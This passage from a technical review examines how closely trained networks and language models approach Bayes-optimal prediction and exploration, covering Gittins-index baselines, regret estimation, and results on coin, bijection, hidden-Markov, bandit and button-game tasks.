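Measuring regret requires a value for U*. Calculating it exactly takes a lot of computation as levers are added, so researchers often use the Gittins index instead. A lever's Gittins index is the guaranteed reward per pull that would be as attractive as the uncertain lever.

The same idea works for a fixed number of pulls. With two pulls left, the unknown lever is exactly as good as an alternative paying λ per pull when

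0.5 + ½ × ⅔ + ½ × λ = 2λ

which gives λ = 5/9, or about 0.556. This is slightly above 0.55, so the agent should try the unknown lever. With one pull left, the index falls to 0.5 and the safe lever is better.

An index is cheap because each calculation involves only one lever. For an endless series of pulls, always pulling the lever with the highest index is exactly optimal under the following conditions:

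- The levers are independent, so a pull of one reveals nothing about another.
- A lever's state changes only when the agent pulls it.
- The agent pulls one lever at a time.
- Later rewards shrink by a constant factor per step (geometric discounting).

*Reinforcement Learning for Finite-Horizon Restless Multi-Armed Multi-Action Bandits* (2021) gives the same list apart from independence. In *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) call the optimality theorem "rather fragile", but they show that the index often performs well even when the theorem's conditions don't hold.

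Most experiments with trained networks use episodes of fixed length, which breaks the requirement of an endless series of pulls. Near the end of an episode, an index computed for endless pulls overvalues exploring because it includes the value of pulls after the episode ends. With rewards discounted by 5% per step, the unknown lever's index is at least 0.65, because pulling it once, then staying forever after a win and leaving forever after a loss, already does as well on average as a safe lever that pays 0.651. Now suppose the safe lever pays 0.6 and only two pulls remain, with no discounting. The index rule tries the unknown lever and can then earn at most 1.133 on average, whereas pulling the safe lever twice earns 1.20. An agent that plays safe would therefore beat this supposedly optimal reference by at least 0.067.

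This error affects published comparisons. Mikulik and colleagues use Gittins indices as the optimum for episodes of 20 pulls with 5% discounting. In an endless episode with that discounting, 36% of the total weight falls after the twentieth pull. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) compares a trained recurrent network with an approximate Gittins rule on levers whose chances of reward are uniformly distributed, averaging over 1,000 problems for each setting. With 50 levers and 10 pulls, the network's average total reward was 6.8 and the Gittins rule's was 6.5. Unless this difference is due to chance, the Gittins rule was suboptimal in that setting. The paper explains that the published algorithms were mostly designed for long-run performance, which leaves some room to beat them in short episodes.

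A suboptimal reference makes the agent's measured regret too low by exactly the amount that the reference falls short of U*.

An index that accounts for the number of pulls left reduces the error but doesn't always remove it. Lattimore gives a counterexample with two pulls and two levers, whose rewards have unknown means and a standard deviation of 1. The agent's estimate of the first lever's mean is 0, with a variance of 1, and its estimate of the second's is ν, with a variance of ½. The index rule picks the second lever when ν exceeds about 0.0825, while the Bayes-optimal policy does so only when ν exceeds about 0.1165. Between those values, the index rule picks the wrong lever and loses up to 0.035 in expected reward.

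The proof of optimality depends on swapping the order of pulls. In an endless discounted series, delaying any lever by one step multiplies its future value by the same factor. When the number of pulls is fixed, a delay leaves one fewer pull to use what a lever reveals, which lowers the value of some levers more than others. The finite-horizon index is still exactly optimal if there are only two levers and the agent knows the mean payoff of one, as in the two-pull task above.

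Lattimore computed the Bayes-optimal policy for two levers and 2,000 pulls and found that its regret was similar to that of the finite-horizon index. He describes the two as "almost indistinguishable" for two levers and short horizons. His comparison doesn't cover the endless-series index or many levers, but it does show that the exact optimum can be computed for two levers. With 20 pulls and win-or-lose rewards, there are only the 10,626 sets of counts mentioned earlier, so there is little reason to use an approximate reference in a study of that size.

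### Sampling noise

An evaluator who doesn't know the exact values in the two-pull task can estimate the safe policy's regret by playing both policies and subtracting their average rewards. The safe policy earns 1.10 every time. The Bayes-optimal policy earns 2, 1 or 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.650, which is 78 times the regret of 0.0083. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the regret takes about 610,000 episodes. With 500 episodes, the standard error is 0.029, more than three times the regret.

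The evaluator knows p even though the agent doesn't, and can credit each pull of the unknown lever with its expected reward, p, instead of the 1 or 0 it returned. Mikulik and colleagues score their agents this way to reduce noise. In the two-pull task, this lowers the standard deviation to 0.435 and the number of episodes needed to about 273,000. Most of the remaining noise comes from differences in p between episodes.

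If test tasks come from the task distribution, the evaluator can reduce the noise further by scoring each pull as the posterior probability of a win given the history. The Bayes-optimal policy then scores either 1.167 or 1.05, the standard deviation falls to 0.058, and about 4,900 episodes are enough. An evaluator who has computed V doesn't need to run the reference policy, because summing V(h) − V(h, a) over the actions in the agent's histories gives the regret. For the safe policy this sum is 0.0083 in every episode, so the estimate has no noise. This method is the counterpart of computing the KL divergence exactly at each sampled history.

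Giving both agents the same tasks usually helps less than it does for predictors, because two agents that pull different levers see different outcomes from then on. In the two-pull task it doesn't help at all, since the safe policy's reward never varies.

Mikulik and colleagues take the absolute value of the average difference in reward, which creates a further problem because noise can no longer cancel out. If the Bayes-optimal policy played two separate sets of 500 episodes of the two-pull task, scored by expected reward, the absolute difference between the two averages would typically be about 0.022, more than twice the regret of the safe policy. The absolute value also hides cases where the agent beats the reference, which are the clearest sign of a faulty reference. A signed difference with its standard error avoids both problems.

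### When the exact optimum is out of reach

For richer tasks, such as mazes with unknown layouts, nobody can compute U* exactly. Evaluators can still put limits on it, since

reward of any policy ≤ U*(β) ≤ expected reward of an agent that is told the task

The best known policy therefore gives a lower bound on U*, and the informed agent gives an upper bound. In Duan and colleagues' hardest lever setting, with 50 levers and 500 pulls, the network earned 438.9 and the Gittins rule earned 463.7. The best of 50 uniformly drawn success probabilities averages 50/51, so an informed agent would earn about 490.2. Ignoring sampling error, the network's Bayes-optimal regret was between 24.8 and 51.3. The bounds are less useful in short episodes, where being told the task is a much bigger advantage. With 50 levers and 10 pulls, the informed agent earns 9.8 and the network 6.8, so the regret could be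 anywhere from 0 to 3.0.

Evaluators can lower the ceiling by giving the informed agent less information. In the two-pull task, an agent that learns p only after its first pull does best by starting with the safe lever, which earns it 0.55 + 0.651 = 1.201 on average. This is still a valid ceiling because the agent has at least as much information as the real agent at every step. It is also much closer to the true optimum of 1.108 than the fully informed agent's 1.3025. If even the informed agent's reward is hard to compute, O'Donoghue describes a method that adds a bonus for uncertainty to each estimated reward. Under stated assumptions, the result is at least the informed agent's expected reward, so it is also a ceiling for U*, though a looser one.

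Evaluators can raise the lower bound by using a planning algorithm that approximates the Bayes-optimal policy. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* presents one called BAMCP. Before each action, BAMCP repeatedly draws a task from the posterior and simulates an episode in it. It keeps a running average of the reward that followed each action at each simulated history, and directs later simulations towards the more promising actions. The paper proves that the estimated values converge to within a chosen precision of the optimal values as the number of simulations grows.

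Planners with limited computing time can fall far short of the Bayes-optimal reward. On a maze with 264 states and up to 1.5 seconds of planning per step, BAMCP collected a total reward of 965, while BFS3, another tree-search planner, collected 241. A trained agent that earned 500 would appear better than optimal if BFS3 were the reference, but poor if BAMCP were. Even 965 is only a lower bound on the optimal reward, and an imperfectly matched one, because BAMCP planned for discounted reward while the paper reported undiscounted totals. An evaluator who relies on a planner should therefore rerun it with more simulations and check whether its reward is still rising. If it is, the agent's measured regret is too low.

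## How close do trained networks come on tasks with a known optimum?

Mikulik and colleagues made the first systematic comparison. They trained LSTMs, recurrent networks with learned gates that control what enters and leaves memory, on fourteen small tasks whose optimum they could calculate. In ten of the tasks, the network forecasts the next toss of a coin, the next roll of a three-sided die, or the next number from a normal or exponential distribution. The other four are two-lever bandits. Every episode has 20 steps. For each task, they trained ten networks from different random starts and tested each on 500 episodes.

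### Coins, dice and levers

The table gives median results for seven of the tasks. For the prediction tasks, the measure is the KL divergence from the Bayes-optimal forecast, summed over the episode. For the lever tasks, it is the absolute difference in reward from an agent that follows Gittins indices.

| Task | Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, uniform prior | KL (nats) | 3.178 | 0.006 |
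| Coin, Beta(1, 5) prior | KL (nats) | 6.079 | 0.001 |
| Three-sided die, uniform prior | KL (nats) | 3.755 | 0.005 |
| Normal numbers, Normal(1, 1) prior on the mean | KL (nats) | 25.304 | 0.030 |
| Exponential numbers, Gamma(1, 0.5) prior on the rate | KL (nats) | 155.484 | 0.066 |
| Win-or-lose levers, uniform prior | Reward | 0.109 | 0.005 |
| Levers with normal rewards, Normal(0, 1) prior on the means | Reward | 0.415 | 0.010 |

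The paper calls the trained networks "virtually indistinguishable" from Bayes-optimal agents but sets no threshold for this. For the uniform coin, a predictor that always forecasts ½ has a total divergence of 2.72 nats over 20 tosses, and one that counts correctly but uses the Beta(½, ½) prior has 0.104. The trained network's total is 0.006, about a seventeenth of the second figure, so it has learned something close to the right prior as well as how to count. Its average divergence is 0.0003 nats per toss, so by Pinsker's inequality its forecasts differ from Laplace's rule by at most 1.2 percentage points on average. Feder and Urbanke's later transformer came closer, with a total of about 0.002 nats over 256 tosses.

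The paper defines its reward measure as a difference in total reward over the episode, but the reported figures only make sense as averages per pull. An untrained network ignores which lever has paid, so on the uniform levers it wins about 10 of 20 pulls. An agent that tries one lever once, then stays with it if it won or switches to the other for good if it lost, wins 11.6 pulls on average. The optimum is at least that high, so the untrained network must fall at least 1.6 short in total. A figure of 0.109 is too small to be that total, but it is plausible as an average per pull, which would be 2.2 per episode.

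On that reading, the trained network's 0.005 is about 0.1 wins per episode, or less than 1% of the optimal agent's total. The true regret could be somewhat larger, because the Gittins rule is not exactly optimal over 20 pulls and the absolute value doesn't show which agent did better.

The networks became near-optimal gradually. Early in training, the ten networks for a task behaved differently from one another, and each improved on some parts of the episode before others. They then approached the Bayes-optimal forecasts in similar ways. Layers of three units are wide enough in principle for the prediction tasks, but the smallest networks needed more training and converged less steadily. The experiments therefore used 32 units per layer for the prediction tasks and 256 for the lever tasks.

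Mikulik and colleagues also trained networks without recurrent memory, which saw only a fixed number of recent steps. These did much worse when the window was short, which shows that forgetting earlier steps hurts performance on these tasks. Widening the window to the whole episode brought performance almost back to the optimum on some tasks, including the dice. On others, performance levelled off even though the network could see every earlier step.

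### Translating between memory and counts

Two agents can give the same forecasts while keeping track of different things. To compare what the agents store, the team borrowed the idea of simulation from computer science. One machine simulates another if there is a consistent translation of the second machine's states into states of the first, such that both give the same outputs and stay in step after every new input. For a neural network the translation can only be approximate. The procedure was roughly this:

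1. Run both agents on the same 500 episodes and record the network's memory and the Bayesian agent's sufficient statistics (for a coin, its counts).
2. Compress the network's memory to as many dimensions as the Bayesian summary has.
3. Train a small extra network to translate one agent's states into the other's.
4. On 500 new episodes, place the translated states in the receiving agent and compare its outputs with those of the original agent.

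Translation worked well from the network to the Bayesian agent, but much worse in the other direction. For the uniform coin, forecasts computed from the translated counts differed from the network's by a total of 0.0006 nats. In the other direction the divergence was 0.030 nats, nearly fifty times as large. The contrast was sharper on the uniform levers, where the difference in reward per pull was 0.002 from network to agent and 0.104 from agent to network, which is about as bad as having an untrained network play.

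Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks store more than they need. Head–tail–head and tail–head–head give the Bayesian agent the same counts, but the network may hold them as two different memory states. One could then recover the counts from the memory state, but not the reverse. The training loss doesn't penalize this redundancy. The procedure may also contribute to the failure, because when the team placed a translated state in the network, they set the remaining dimensions of its memory to their average values, a combination the network may never reach by itself.

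Without the output comparison, an accurate state translation is weak evidence that training taught the network to track counts, because untrained networks also scored well on it. On the uniform levers, the mean squared error in translating memory into counts was 0.036 before training and 0.023 after. On another lever task, it rose from 0.028 to 0.040. The proposed explanation is that a large random recurrent network puts almost every history in a different memory state, so a translator can learn to read the counts from it.

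### Coins that change at hidden times

When a coin's bias is fixed, the optimal predictor only has to count heads and tails. Genewein and colleagues made the problem harder by letting the bias change at times not revealed to the predictor. After a few surprising tosses, the predictor has to weigh the chance that the bias has changed against the chance that the old bias produced an unusual run.

In one version, a sequence has a ½ chance of a change at its midpoint. If it changes there, each half has a ½ chance of a further change at its own midpoint, and so on. Each new coin has a bias drawn from the Beta(½, ½) prior. Suppose a sequence has four tosses and the first two are heads. The optimal forecast for the third toss works out as follows:

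1. The prior probability that one coin produces all four tosses is ½. The probability that the coin changes after toss 2 but not before is ¼, and the probability that it changes after both toss 1 and toss 2 is also ¼.
2. Two heads have probability ½ × ¾ = 3/8 if they come from one coin, and ½ × ½ = ¼ if they come from two.
3. The posterior probability that the coin is still the same at toss 3 is (½ × 3/8) ÷ (½ × 3/8 + ¼ × 3/8 + ¼ × ¼), or 0.545.
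4. The old coin gives heads with probability 2.5/3 = 0.833 and a new one with probability 0.5, so the forecast is 0.545 × 0.833 + 0.455 × 0.5 = 0.682.

A predictor that assumed a constant coin would forecast 0.833. For 256 tosses there are too many possible patterns of change to enumerate, but an algorithm called Partition Tree Weighting (PTW) computes the exact average over all of them with little extra computation. A second exact algorithm, LIN, covers a different prior, which allows a change after any toss. Genewein and colleagues generated training sequences from each algorithm's prior, so that algorithm is the Bayes-optimal predictor for those sequences. They also used a reference predictor that is given the times of the changes but not the coin's bias. No predictor that has to infer the changes can beat it on average.

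The team tested five designs: a plain recurrent network, an LSTM, a version of each with added stack memory, and a transformer. They trained each design from ten random starts and tested it on 10,000 sequences of 256 tosses, measuring regret against an oracle that knows the bias at every toss. If a network matches PTW's regret on sequences drawn from PTW's own prior, its forecasts must also agree with PTW's on average.

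The best network of each design came close to the optimum on every prior, except that the plain recurrent network had a slightly larger error on the PTW sequences. On the LIN sequences, every design matched the exact algorithm almost perfectly from all ten random starts. When the coin changed at regular intervals, the networks learned the schedule and did about as well as the reference that is given the change times. In some cases the median network was further from the optimum than the best one, so a single training run could overstate or understate how close a design comes.

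These experiments extend the evidence from a task that needs only two counts to one that needs a weighted average over many possible pasts. They also show that several quite different architectures can come close to the optimum. However, the paper graphs the gaps without giving numbers, so they are hard to compare with the 0.006 nats for the fixed coin.

Genewein and colleagues took networks trained on sequences of 256 PTW tosses and tested them on sequences of up to 4,096. The difference in total regret between the networks and PTW grew with length for every design, and the two LSTM designs performed best. Some growth is expected because regret adds up over tosses, so even a constant gap per toss would make the total difference 16 times as large at 4,096 tosses as at 256.

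The test also changes the prior. The coin has a ½ chance of changing after toss 128 in a sequence of 256 tosses, but only a 1/32 chance in a sequence of 4,096, where a change at that point requires five successive splits. A network that had perfectly learned the prior for 256 tosses would therefore make suboptimal forecasts on longer sequences, so the growing gap reflects both the network's errors and the change in prior.

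### Eliminating possibilities and tracking hidden states

Agarwal and colleagues designed tasks with so many possible cases that a network can't succeed by memorising them. The first uses a bijection, a rule that pairs each of 20 inputs with a different one of 20 outputs. The network sees some pairs and then predicts the output for a new input. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such rules, and every training sequence uses a fresh one.

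The optimal forecast gives zero probability to outputs that have already appeared and equal probability to the rest, so after 18 pairs the two remaining outputs get ½ each. The network doesn't need to remember which input went with which output. A network that closely matches this forecast is eliminating used outputs accurately, but the task requires less inference than the number of possible rules suggests.

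The second task uses a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between five hidden states and emits one of five visible symbols at each step. The sequence opens with a description of the process, and the network then forecasts the hidden state at each step. Because the network is told how the process works, it only has to infer the current state.

The optimal method is the forward algorithm. At each step, it uses the transition probabilities to predict the next state from the current beliefs, multiplies each state's predicted probability by the probability of the new symbol in that state, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose there are only two states, the current beliefs are 0.8 and 0.2, and the process stays in the same state with probability 0.9. The beliefs before the next symbol are then 0.74 and 0.26. If the next symbol has probability 0.2 in the first state and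 0.6 in the second, the products are 0.148 and 0.156, which rescale to 0.487 and 0.513.

Transformers with about 2.7 million weights came very close to Bayes-optimal forecasts on both tasks, with an average KL divergence of 8.2 × 10⁻⁴ nats for bijections and 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ for hidden states. On a third task, regression with normally distributed unknowns, a smaller transformer had a divergence of 0.034 nats, about forty times the bijection figure. At that divergence, the transformer's forecast and the optimal one can differ by as much as 13 percentage points.

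The total variation figures reported with the first two results don't fit them. Pinsker's inequality allows at most 0.0074 for the hidden-state result and 0.0202 for the bijection result, but the paper reports 0.018 and 0.027. The paper may omit the factor of one half from its definition of total variation, which would double the limits to 0.0148 and 0.0405. That would explain the bijection figure but not the hidden-state figure. The mismatch could also arise if one column gives averages and the other gives maxima. Both figures remain in the paper's fifth version.

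A second oddity is the direction of the divergence. Agarwal and colleagues state that KL(model ‖ Bayes) stays below 0.01 nats at every position of the bijection task. But the Bayes-optimal forecast gives zero probability to outputs that have already been used, while a transformer's output layer normally gives every symbol some probability. KL(model ‖ Bayes) would then be infinite, so they presumably computed the other direction or adjusted the zeros. All this leaves the exact size of the gap uncertain, but it doesn't suggest that the networks were far from optimal.

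The hidden-state transformer got worse on sequences longer than those in training. Its average entropy error was 0.000075 bits at the training length of 20 steps, 0.0125 bits at 30 and 0.0288 bits at 50. The error at 50 steps is almost 400 times the error at 20, though it is still small compared with the 2.32 bits of complete uncertainty over five states. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the error grows smoothly, with no jump at step 20, and take this as strong evidence that the network learned a general updating rule. Such a rule would have to be approximate, with errors that build up.

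### Does the architecture matter?

Agarwal and colleagues also compared four architectures. Mamba is a recurrent design whose memory updates depend on the current input. The MLP has neither memory nor attention and receives the whole history as one long input. In the added recall task, the network has to find the item paired with a given cue.

| Architecture | Bijection, entropy error (bits) | Hidden states, entropy error (bits) | Recall accuracy |
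|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | – |

The paper attributes the pattern to differences in three abilities: accumulating evidence, carrying beliefs forward as the hidden state changes, and retrieving items by content. It credits transformers with all three, Mamba with the first two, and LSTMs with only the first.

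The ranking depends heavily on how each network was set up. The transformer in this table has a hidden-state error of 0.049 bits, while the one described earlier, which is nearly the same size but was tuned for the task, has an error of 0.000075 bits. The first error is about 650 times the second, a much larger gap than Mamba's twofold advantage over the transformer in this table.

The LSTM's failure on hidden states also needs a narrower explanation than an inability to carry beliefs forward. LSTMs did very well in Genewein and colleagues' experiments on coins that change at hidden times, a task that requires carrying beliefs forward. But the pattern of change in those experiments was the same throughout training, so the network could store it in its weights. In the hidden Markov task, the network must read new transition probabilities at the start of each sequence and apply them, which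 the LSTMs may not have learned to do. Agarwal and colleagues limit their conclusion to their own training procedure.

The MLP is a weak baseline. On bijections, a predictor that ignores the history and gives all 20 outputs equal probability has an average entropy error of about 1.11 bits over the first 19 positions. The MLP's error is higher, at 1.85 bits, so its failure may partly reflect poor training.

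### Choosing between kinds of rule

Each task so far involves only one family of possibilities. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) tests whether a transformer can also work out which family a rule belongs to. In the first experiment, the rule is equally likely to be an arbitrary bijection on the numbers 0 to 15 or a rotation, which adds the same constant to every number and wraps around at 16.

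Suppose the first pair is 3 → 7. This pair has probability 1/16 under both families, so the posterior stays at ½ each. If the rule is a rotation, it adds 4, and input 10 must give 14. An arbitrary bijection gives 14 with probability 1/15. If the second pair is 10 → 14, the odds in favour of a rotation become 15 to 1, which is a posterior of 0.938. A third pair that fits raises the odds to 15 × 14 = 210 to 1, or 0.995. The optimal predictor then puts nearly all its probability on the rotation's answer, even though billions of arbitrary bijections fit the same three pairs.

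The other rules in the study include involutions, which swap numbers in pairs, so that 3 → 9 implies 9 → 3. A network can detect a swap without arithmetic by checking whether the current input has already appeared as an output. Dalal and colleagues ran most of the tests twice, once with the numbers as symbols and once with the symbols relabelled at random in every episode. For rotations, the relabelled sequences began with a header giving the new order of the symbols. The table shows the average entropy error of transformers with about 2.8 million weights.

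| Comparison | Numbers (bits) | Relabelled symbols (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps or any bijection | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Swaps or cycles of three | 0.077 | 0.076 |
| Rotation or any bijection | 0.12 | 1.28 |
| Multiplication by a constant or any bijection | 0.03 | 1.17 |
| ax + b or any bijection | 1.11 | – |

A network could have low entropy error and still be confident in the wrong answer, so Dalal and colleagues also inferred each network's posterior for the family from the probability it gave to the output that the structured rule predicts. For swaps, this posterior was within 0.004 of the correct one on average, so the close match in entropy reflects the right choice of family. In the comparison with cycles of three, neither family contains the other, so a network can't succeed just by preferring the more restricted rule until something contradicts it.

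With relabelled symbols, the transformer didn't learn to recognise rotations at all. Its average entropy error was 1.28 bits, and a predictor that rules out used outputs but never considers rotations would have an error of about 1.27 bits on this task. Increasing the network to 316 million weights only reduced the error to 1.17 bits, and training a 25-million-weight version for 500,000 steps made no difference.

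The error fell to 0.009 bits when the team relabelled the numbers once and kept the same labels for every episode, so the arbitrary symbols were not themselves the obstacle. Nor was reading the header, since a network trained only to translate symbols back into numbers reached 100% accuracy within 1,500 steps. Networks can learn translation and addition separately, but training did not combine them. A network trained to translate a symbol and then add a constant got only 18.6% of answers right after 150,000 steps, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

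Even with plain numbers, the transformer failed to learn rules of the form ax + b (again wrapping around, this time at 17) and polynomials up to degree five. A network nine times larger did no better on ax + b. Dalal and colleagues suggest that these rules need longer chains of arithmetic than training can discover, but they didn't try everything that had helped with rotations. In the one rotation run they describe without a gradual training schedule, the network showed no sign of recognising rotations for 80,000 steps, then suddenly learned to do so. The ax + b networks trained for 150,000 steps without such a schedule, so the failure could be one of convergence, in the sense of the first section, or of what the network can represent.

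The same architecture, trained on the same loss, can come within 0.01 bits of the optimum on one family of rules and miss it by more than a bit on another. Near-optimal results on coins or swaps are therefore weak evidence that a network will come as close on a new task, even one that looks just as simple to a person.

### Language models on the same test

Dalal and colleagues gave the swap task to five general-purpose language models released in 2024 and 2025. They told each model that the rule was a bijection on the numbers 0 to 15, listed some pairs and asked for the next output. The average entropy error ranged from 0.55 bits for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.07 bits for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o had the most accurate posterior for the family, with an average error of 0.18. Its entropy error was 0.60 bits, about 55 times that of the small transformer trained for the task, and the paper's headline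 comparison is based on this figure.

The language models' forecasts changed in the right direction, becoming more certain as the models saw more pairs. The factor of 55 is much less reliable, for two reasons. The first is how the researchers measured the forecasts. For OpenAI's models, they could see the probabilities of only the five most likely next tokens, so they spread the remaining probability evenly over the other possible answers. For Claude and Gemini, they drew 20 answers per question and used the frequencies. Where the correct forecast is uniform over 13 outputs, entropy estimated from 20 draws is too low by about 0.5 bits on average, so even a perfect forecaster would appear to have an error almost as large as Claude's overall average.

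The second reason is the prior. The small transformer had trained on sequences in which half the rules were swaps. The language models' prompt didn't say this and mentioned only bijections. In one of the paper's examples, three pairs that fit a swap multiply the odds by 17.2, which raises the probability of a swap from 0.5 to 0.95. A Bayesian agent that started with a 1% probability for swaps would reach only 0.15 on the same evidence. The measured gap therefore includes the effect of a different but perhaps reasonable prior, along with any errors in updating. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and treat the comparison as directional only.

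GPT-4o's most likely next token was correct 21.4% of the time, and it gave the right answer a probability of 98.7% where the evidence for a swap was strong. When the researchers asked it to reason step by step first, its accuracy fell to 9.0%. In its reasoning, it correctly explained that a bijection can't reuse an output, but it didn't mention the swaps and guessed among the remaining numbers. The researchers tried only one wording of the prompt.

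## How close do agents come when they must gather their own information?

In the prediction tasks so far, the experimenter supplied every observation, so an agent could fall short only by using the evidence poorly. An agent that chooses what to observe can also fall short by collecting unhelpful evidence, and its reward alone doesn't show which problem caused the shortfall. Mikulik and colleagues' networks came within about 1% of the optimum on two-lever tasks. Later studies used tasks that leave more room for both kinds of error.

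### One odd button among four

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) presents a game that separates the two. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red half the time. The game lasts 2 to 15 rounds. In each round, a random selection of buttons is unavailable, and the player presses one of the others. After the last round, the player names the biased button, and only this answer counts.

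To apply Bayes' rule here, we can start every button with a weight of 1. A red multiplies the pressed button's weight by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and a green multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. A button's posterior probability is its weight divided by the total, so after one red on button A, its probability is 1.8/4.8 = 0.375.

Suppose one press remains and every button is available.

- If the player presses A again, red makes A the best answer and green makes any other button the best answer. The player is then right 44.2% of the time.
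- If the player presses B, even a red only brings B level with A. A is still as good an answer as any, so the player is right 37.5% of the time, the same as with no press at all.

Pressing B therefore loses 6.7 percentage points, even if the player reasons perfectly afterwards. A player can also press A, see green and still answer A. That answer is right only 10.7% of the time, compared with 29.8% for each of the other buttons. This loss comes entirely from using the evidence poorly.

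The counts of reds and greens for each button are a sufficient statistic, and only 490,314 sets of counts are possible in 15 rounds. Working backwards from the end of the game therefore takes seconds and gives the exact optimal success rate, which is 41.7% with two rounds, 83.4% with fifteen, and 67.8% on average. With these settings, it is always best to press the available button most likely to be biased. In some other versions of the game, this rule falls short of the optimum by up to 0.23 points.

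### Splitting the shortfall in two

To separate the two kinds of error, Guiomar and colleagues keep the player's observations but replace the final answer with the most probable button given those observations. Then

sampling loss = optimal success − success with the replaced answers

inference loss = success with the replaced answers − the player's actual success

The two add up to the whole shortfall. Forty-six people played 100 games each and averaged about 61%, with a sampling loss of 1.5 points and an inference loss of 5.8. People chose their presses almost optimally and lost most of their points on the final answer. (The best participant scored 77%, above the optimum, which is possible by luck over 100 games.)

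Language models that reasoned at length had the opposite profile, losing more to sampling than to inference. The team tested eight models at both low and high reasoning effort. High effort cut the average inference loss by 10.9 points (about 79%), to 2.9, and the average sampling loss by 3.0 points (37%), to 5.1. GPT-5 mini, one of the best performers, matched people's overall success but made different mistakes, with a sampling loss of 4.1 and an inference loss of 1.2.

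Sampling loss was higher than the human figure in all 36 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The difference was statistically significant in all but one, Gemini 2.5 Pro at high effort, which lost 2.8 points. The higher losses don't seem to come from thinking too little about the presses, since at high effort GPT-OSS 20B used roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens on each press and 2,000 to 5,000 on the final answer.

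The split is imperfect because sampling loss includes the effects of bad beliefs. A player who is wrong about which button is most likely will press the wrong one even with the right rule for pressing. The models also sometimes chose unavailable buttons, which the human interface prevented, but leaving out those games changes the two reductions only slightly, to 10.4 and 3.9 points. The estimates are also noisy. The widths of the published intervals are consistent with scoring each answer as right or wrong, which gives a standard error of about 0.9 points over 2,800 games. The models date from 2025 and the game had one set of probabilities, so the figures may not apply to current models or other games.

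### Memory and decisiveness

The team then modelled each player as the optimal player with adjustable faults, and fitted this model to the player's choices. Two of these faults matter most for the final answer.

The memory parameter β sets how much each round's evidence counts. At β = 0, all rounds count equally. A positive β makes the player forgetful, so evidence from k rounds ago counts only e^(−βk) as much as the latest. A negative β makes the player stubborn, so each round counts less than the one before.

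The sharpness parameter κ sets how strongly the player favours the buttons it believes are more likely to be right. With perfect memory and no favourite button, the player picks each button with probability proportional to its posterior probability raised to the power κ. A player with κ = 0 picks at random, one with κ = 1 picks each button as often as it is likely to be right, and one with a very large κ almost always picks the most probable button.

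A 15-round game from the paper illustrates both. Button C came up red five times and green twice, for a weight of 0.76. Button A came up red three times and green once, for a weight of 1.17. The other two buttons each had one red and one green. A is the best answer, with a posterior of 0.44 against 0.29 for C. A player with κ = 1 would choose A 44% of the time, and one with κ = 3 would choose it about 75% of the time.

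At low effort, GPT-OSS 20B answered C, and its reasoning mentioned only that C had shown red in the first two rounds. A stubborn memory with β = −0.2 gives the same answer, putting C ahead of A by 2.3 to 1 because C's reds came early. At high effort the model answered A, but it did so by comparing the share of reds, 3/4 for A against 5/7 for C. This differs from Bayes' rule because it ranks a button with one red from one press (weight 1.8) above a button with eight reds and one green (weight 22). A correct answer in one game is therefore poor evidence of optimal inference.

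Sharpness accounted for 63% of the variation in inference loss across the language models. Giving the simulated optimal player a low κ added 39 points of inference loss. Giving it a faulty memory added 17 to 21 points of inference loss and 3 to 4 points of sampling loss, which confirms that memory errors cause some sampling loss. High effort moved β towards zero and raised κ. A third parameter, which sets how strongly the evidence guides the presses, changed less and stayed below its optimal value.

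Two papers from October 2026 separate beliefs from choices in other ways. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) removes inference errors by giving small transformers the exact posterior as input. Their remaining regret against a reference policy averaged 0.053 nats per episode, with a standard error of 0.029, so most of it could be noise. Larger differences between types of episode partly cancel in this average, since the transformers did better than the reference on two of the four types and worse on the other two.

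*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) instead compares each action with the agent's own estimated belief. Suppose a correct choice pays 1, and an agent believes that the left door is correct with probability 0.6 but chooses the right door. Under its own belief, its expected payoff is 0.4, which is 0.6 less than that of an agent that knows the answer. Choosing the left door would have reduced this shortfall to 0.4, which is the value of knowing the answer. The other 0.2 is the belief-action gap, the loss from not taking the best action under the agent's belief. An agent with badly wrong beliefs can still have a gap of zero if it acts on them consistently, so this measure can supplement a comparison with the Bayes-optimal policy but can't replace it.

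### Agents trained on the task itself

None of the language models had trained on the button game. In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent agents on ten task settings with a computable optimum. One type learned from reward alone, using the RL² method of Duan and colleagues. The other also had a module that learned to predict the next observation and reward. This module passed a compact summary of the history to the part of the agent that chose actions, and only the prediction errors trained that summary.

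| Task | What the agent doesn't know | Reward only | With prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fixed levers | Each lever's chance of reward | Near-optimal | Near-optimal |
| Two changing levers (three versions) | Each lever's current state | Near-optimal | Near-optimal |
| Fixed tiger (two versions) | Which door hides the tiger | Near-optimal | Near-optimal |
| Moving tiger, 80% accurate sounds | Where the tiger is now | Near-optimal | Near-optimal |
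| Moving tiger, 70% accurate sounds | Where the tiger is now | Falls short | Near-optimal |
| Oracle lever | Which of ten levers pays 5 | Falls short | Near-optimal |
| Cart on a track | Which end is the goal | Near-optimal | Near-optimal |

The oracle task has eleven levers and six pulls. One of the first ten levers pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh lever, the oracle, pays a tenth of the winning lever's number, so a reward of 0.3 means that lever 3 pays 5. The oracle pays 0.55 on average, while a random ordinary lever pays 1.4. Pulling the oracle first is still right, because the remaining five pulls then earn 5 each, for an average total of 25.55 before discounting. Searching the ordinary levers one by one averages 14.4. The reward-only agents learned to pull the oracle first, but they didn't consistently pull the lever it pointed to. The reasoning language models mostly collected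 evidence poorly but used it well.

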